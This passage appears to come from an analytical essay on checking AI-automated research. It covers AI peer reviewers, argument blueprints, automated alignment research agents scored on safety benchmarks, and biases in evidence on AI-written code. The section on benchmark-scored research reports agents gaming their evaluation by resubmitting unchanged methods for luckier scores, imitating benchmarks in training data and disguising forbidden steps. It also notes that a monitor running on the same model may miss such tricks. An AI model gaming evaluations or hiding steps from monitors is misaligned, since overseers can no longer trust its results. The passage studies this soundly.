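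The AI reviews were worse at separating the fatal objections from the minor ones. They put both in the same list and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected without hesitation. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Judging which objection matters most is more likely to require tacit knowledge than spotting the objections. One reviewer also wrote that he knew from experience that the agent's signals don't work. He could state this in a sentence, so it isn't necessarily tacit knowledge, but an outsider might have needed weeks of experiments to learn it.

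Two papers are too few to settle this, and because both were poor, an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts just as often. The experts knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They released the reviews and the agents' records, but the grading is hard for anyone else to repeat because their design needed experts with months of preparation.

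A clearer paper would have taken less work to judge. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) argues that prose hides the structure of an argument, so every reader has to reconstruct it. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. A blueprint of the paper on prediction models would have shown that its claim about all internal signals rested on tests of only a few. It would have helped less with the choice of personality traits, because a reader needs to know the field to see that better-founded sets of traits exist.

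### Research that benchmarks can score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents research problems with measurable targets. Each target was a known kind of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception or giving in to a user's false belief. The agents proposed training methods, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated

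share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model makes no progress on even one benchmark. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores 0 instead of the 0.33 that an arithmetic mean would give, so the agents couldn't win by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

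With this set-up, judging another method took no expert time. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and mostly kept working in longer conversations with an automated auditor called Petri and on models up to 4.7 times as large. People had done the difficult judging beforehand, when they chose and validated the benchmarks, and could use that work to judge all 1,601 proposed methods.

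If an agent tries 150 equally good methods and the scores contain random error, the highest score will on average be too high by about 2.6 standard deviations of that error. The hidden benchmark helps correct for this. The researchers confirmed 39 attempts at cheating, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or disguised forbidden steps. The monitor that looked for cheating ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that a different checker would have caught.

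Chen and colleagues tested general ability only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged other skills without lowering its scores. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks. And a benchmark can't reveal a kind of bad behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

In the main experiments the agents never trained against Petri, so its audits were a separate check. In a later experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using Petri scores as its target. The resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but a fair comparison would need a test the agent hadn't optimised for.

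### What experiments add

Reviewers can find only the flaws they are able to recognise, whereas an experiment can expose an error that all of them share. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 corrected this belief. An experiment therefore gives evaluators a check that doesn't depend on following the AI system's reasoning, and this check becomes more valuable as the capability gap widens.

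Research slows down when each test takes days. Half-hour training runs let the agents in Chen and colleagues' study try around 150 methods per problem within two days. But some bad behaviour may appear only after a model has been working on its own for days. If each test took three days and five agents each ran one test at a time, 150 results would take 90 days. More computers would allow more tests to run at once, but each test would still take three days, so ten ideas that each depended on the previous result would take a month. Chen and colleagues worry that work on alignment will therefore improve more slowly than work on capability, where feedback is easier to get. A developer that releases a new model every few months may have to choose between waiting for a result and relying on a quicker test that might not predict it.

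Experiments also don't remove the need for judgement. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study ran hundreds of working experiments, but on data too narrow to support their conclusions, and it took experts to see that. In alignment, the most informative experiment may be too dangerous to run, because nobody can safely test whether a powerful system would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. Researchers have to use safer substitutes, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that judging how much they reveal is the kind of task on which people make systematic mistakes.

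### What the records leave out

Much of the field evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the result. The study on automated alignment research has three authors, two of whom list Anthropic or its fellowship programme as their affiliation, and the agents ran on Anthropic's models. The team has published its code and benchmarks, so others can repeat the main experiments. The software company in He and colleagues' study had no part in the analysis, but it decided which pull requests to label as written by AI, and outsiders can't inspect its data.

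Less scrutiny at the company can look like a lower verification cost, as with the patent examiners who searched less after promotion. Suppose a review with comments takes 30 minutes and a silent approval takes 2. With the old shares of each, people would spend an average of 12.7 minutes on each pull request, and with the new shares, about 7.2. Human time per pull request would fall by 43%, although nobody would have become faster at finding flaws.

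Some flaws in recent work also haven't had time to appear. If half of all hidden faults surfaced within a year, and half of the remainder in each year after that, 16% would have surfaced after three months and 58% after fifteen. New code would then seem to have about a quarter as many faults as code a year older, even if the two were equally faulty. At the company in the study, AI's share of pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, and the data ends in April 2026. Much of the AI-written code was therefore less than six months old. Comparing old and new code at the same age would remove this bias, but nobody can do that yet for faults that take years to surface.
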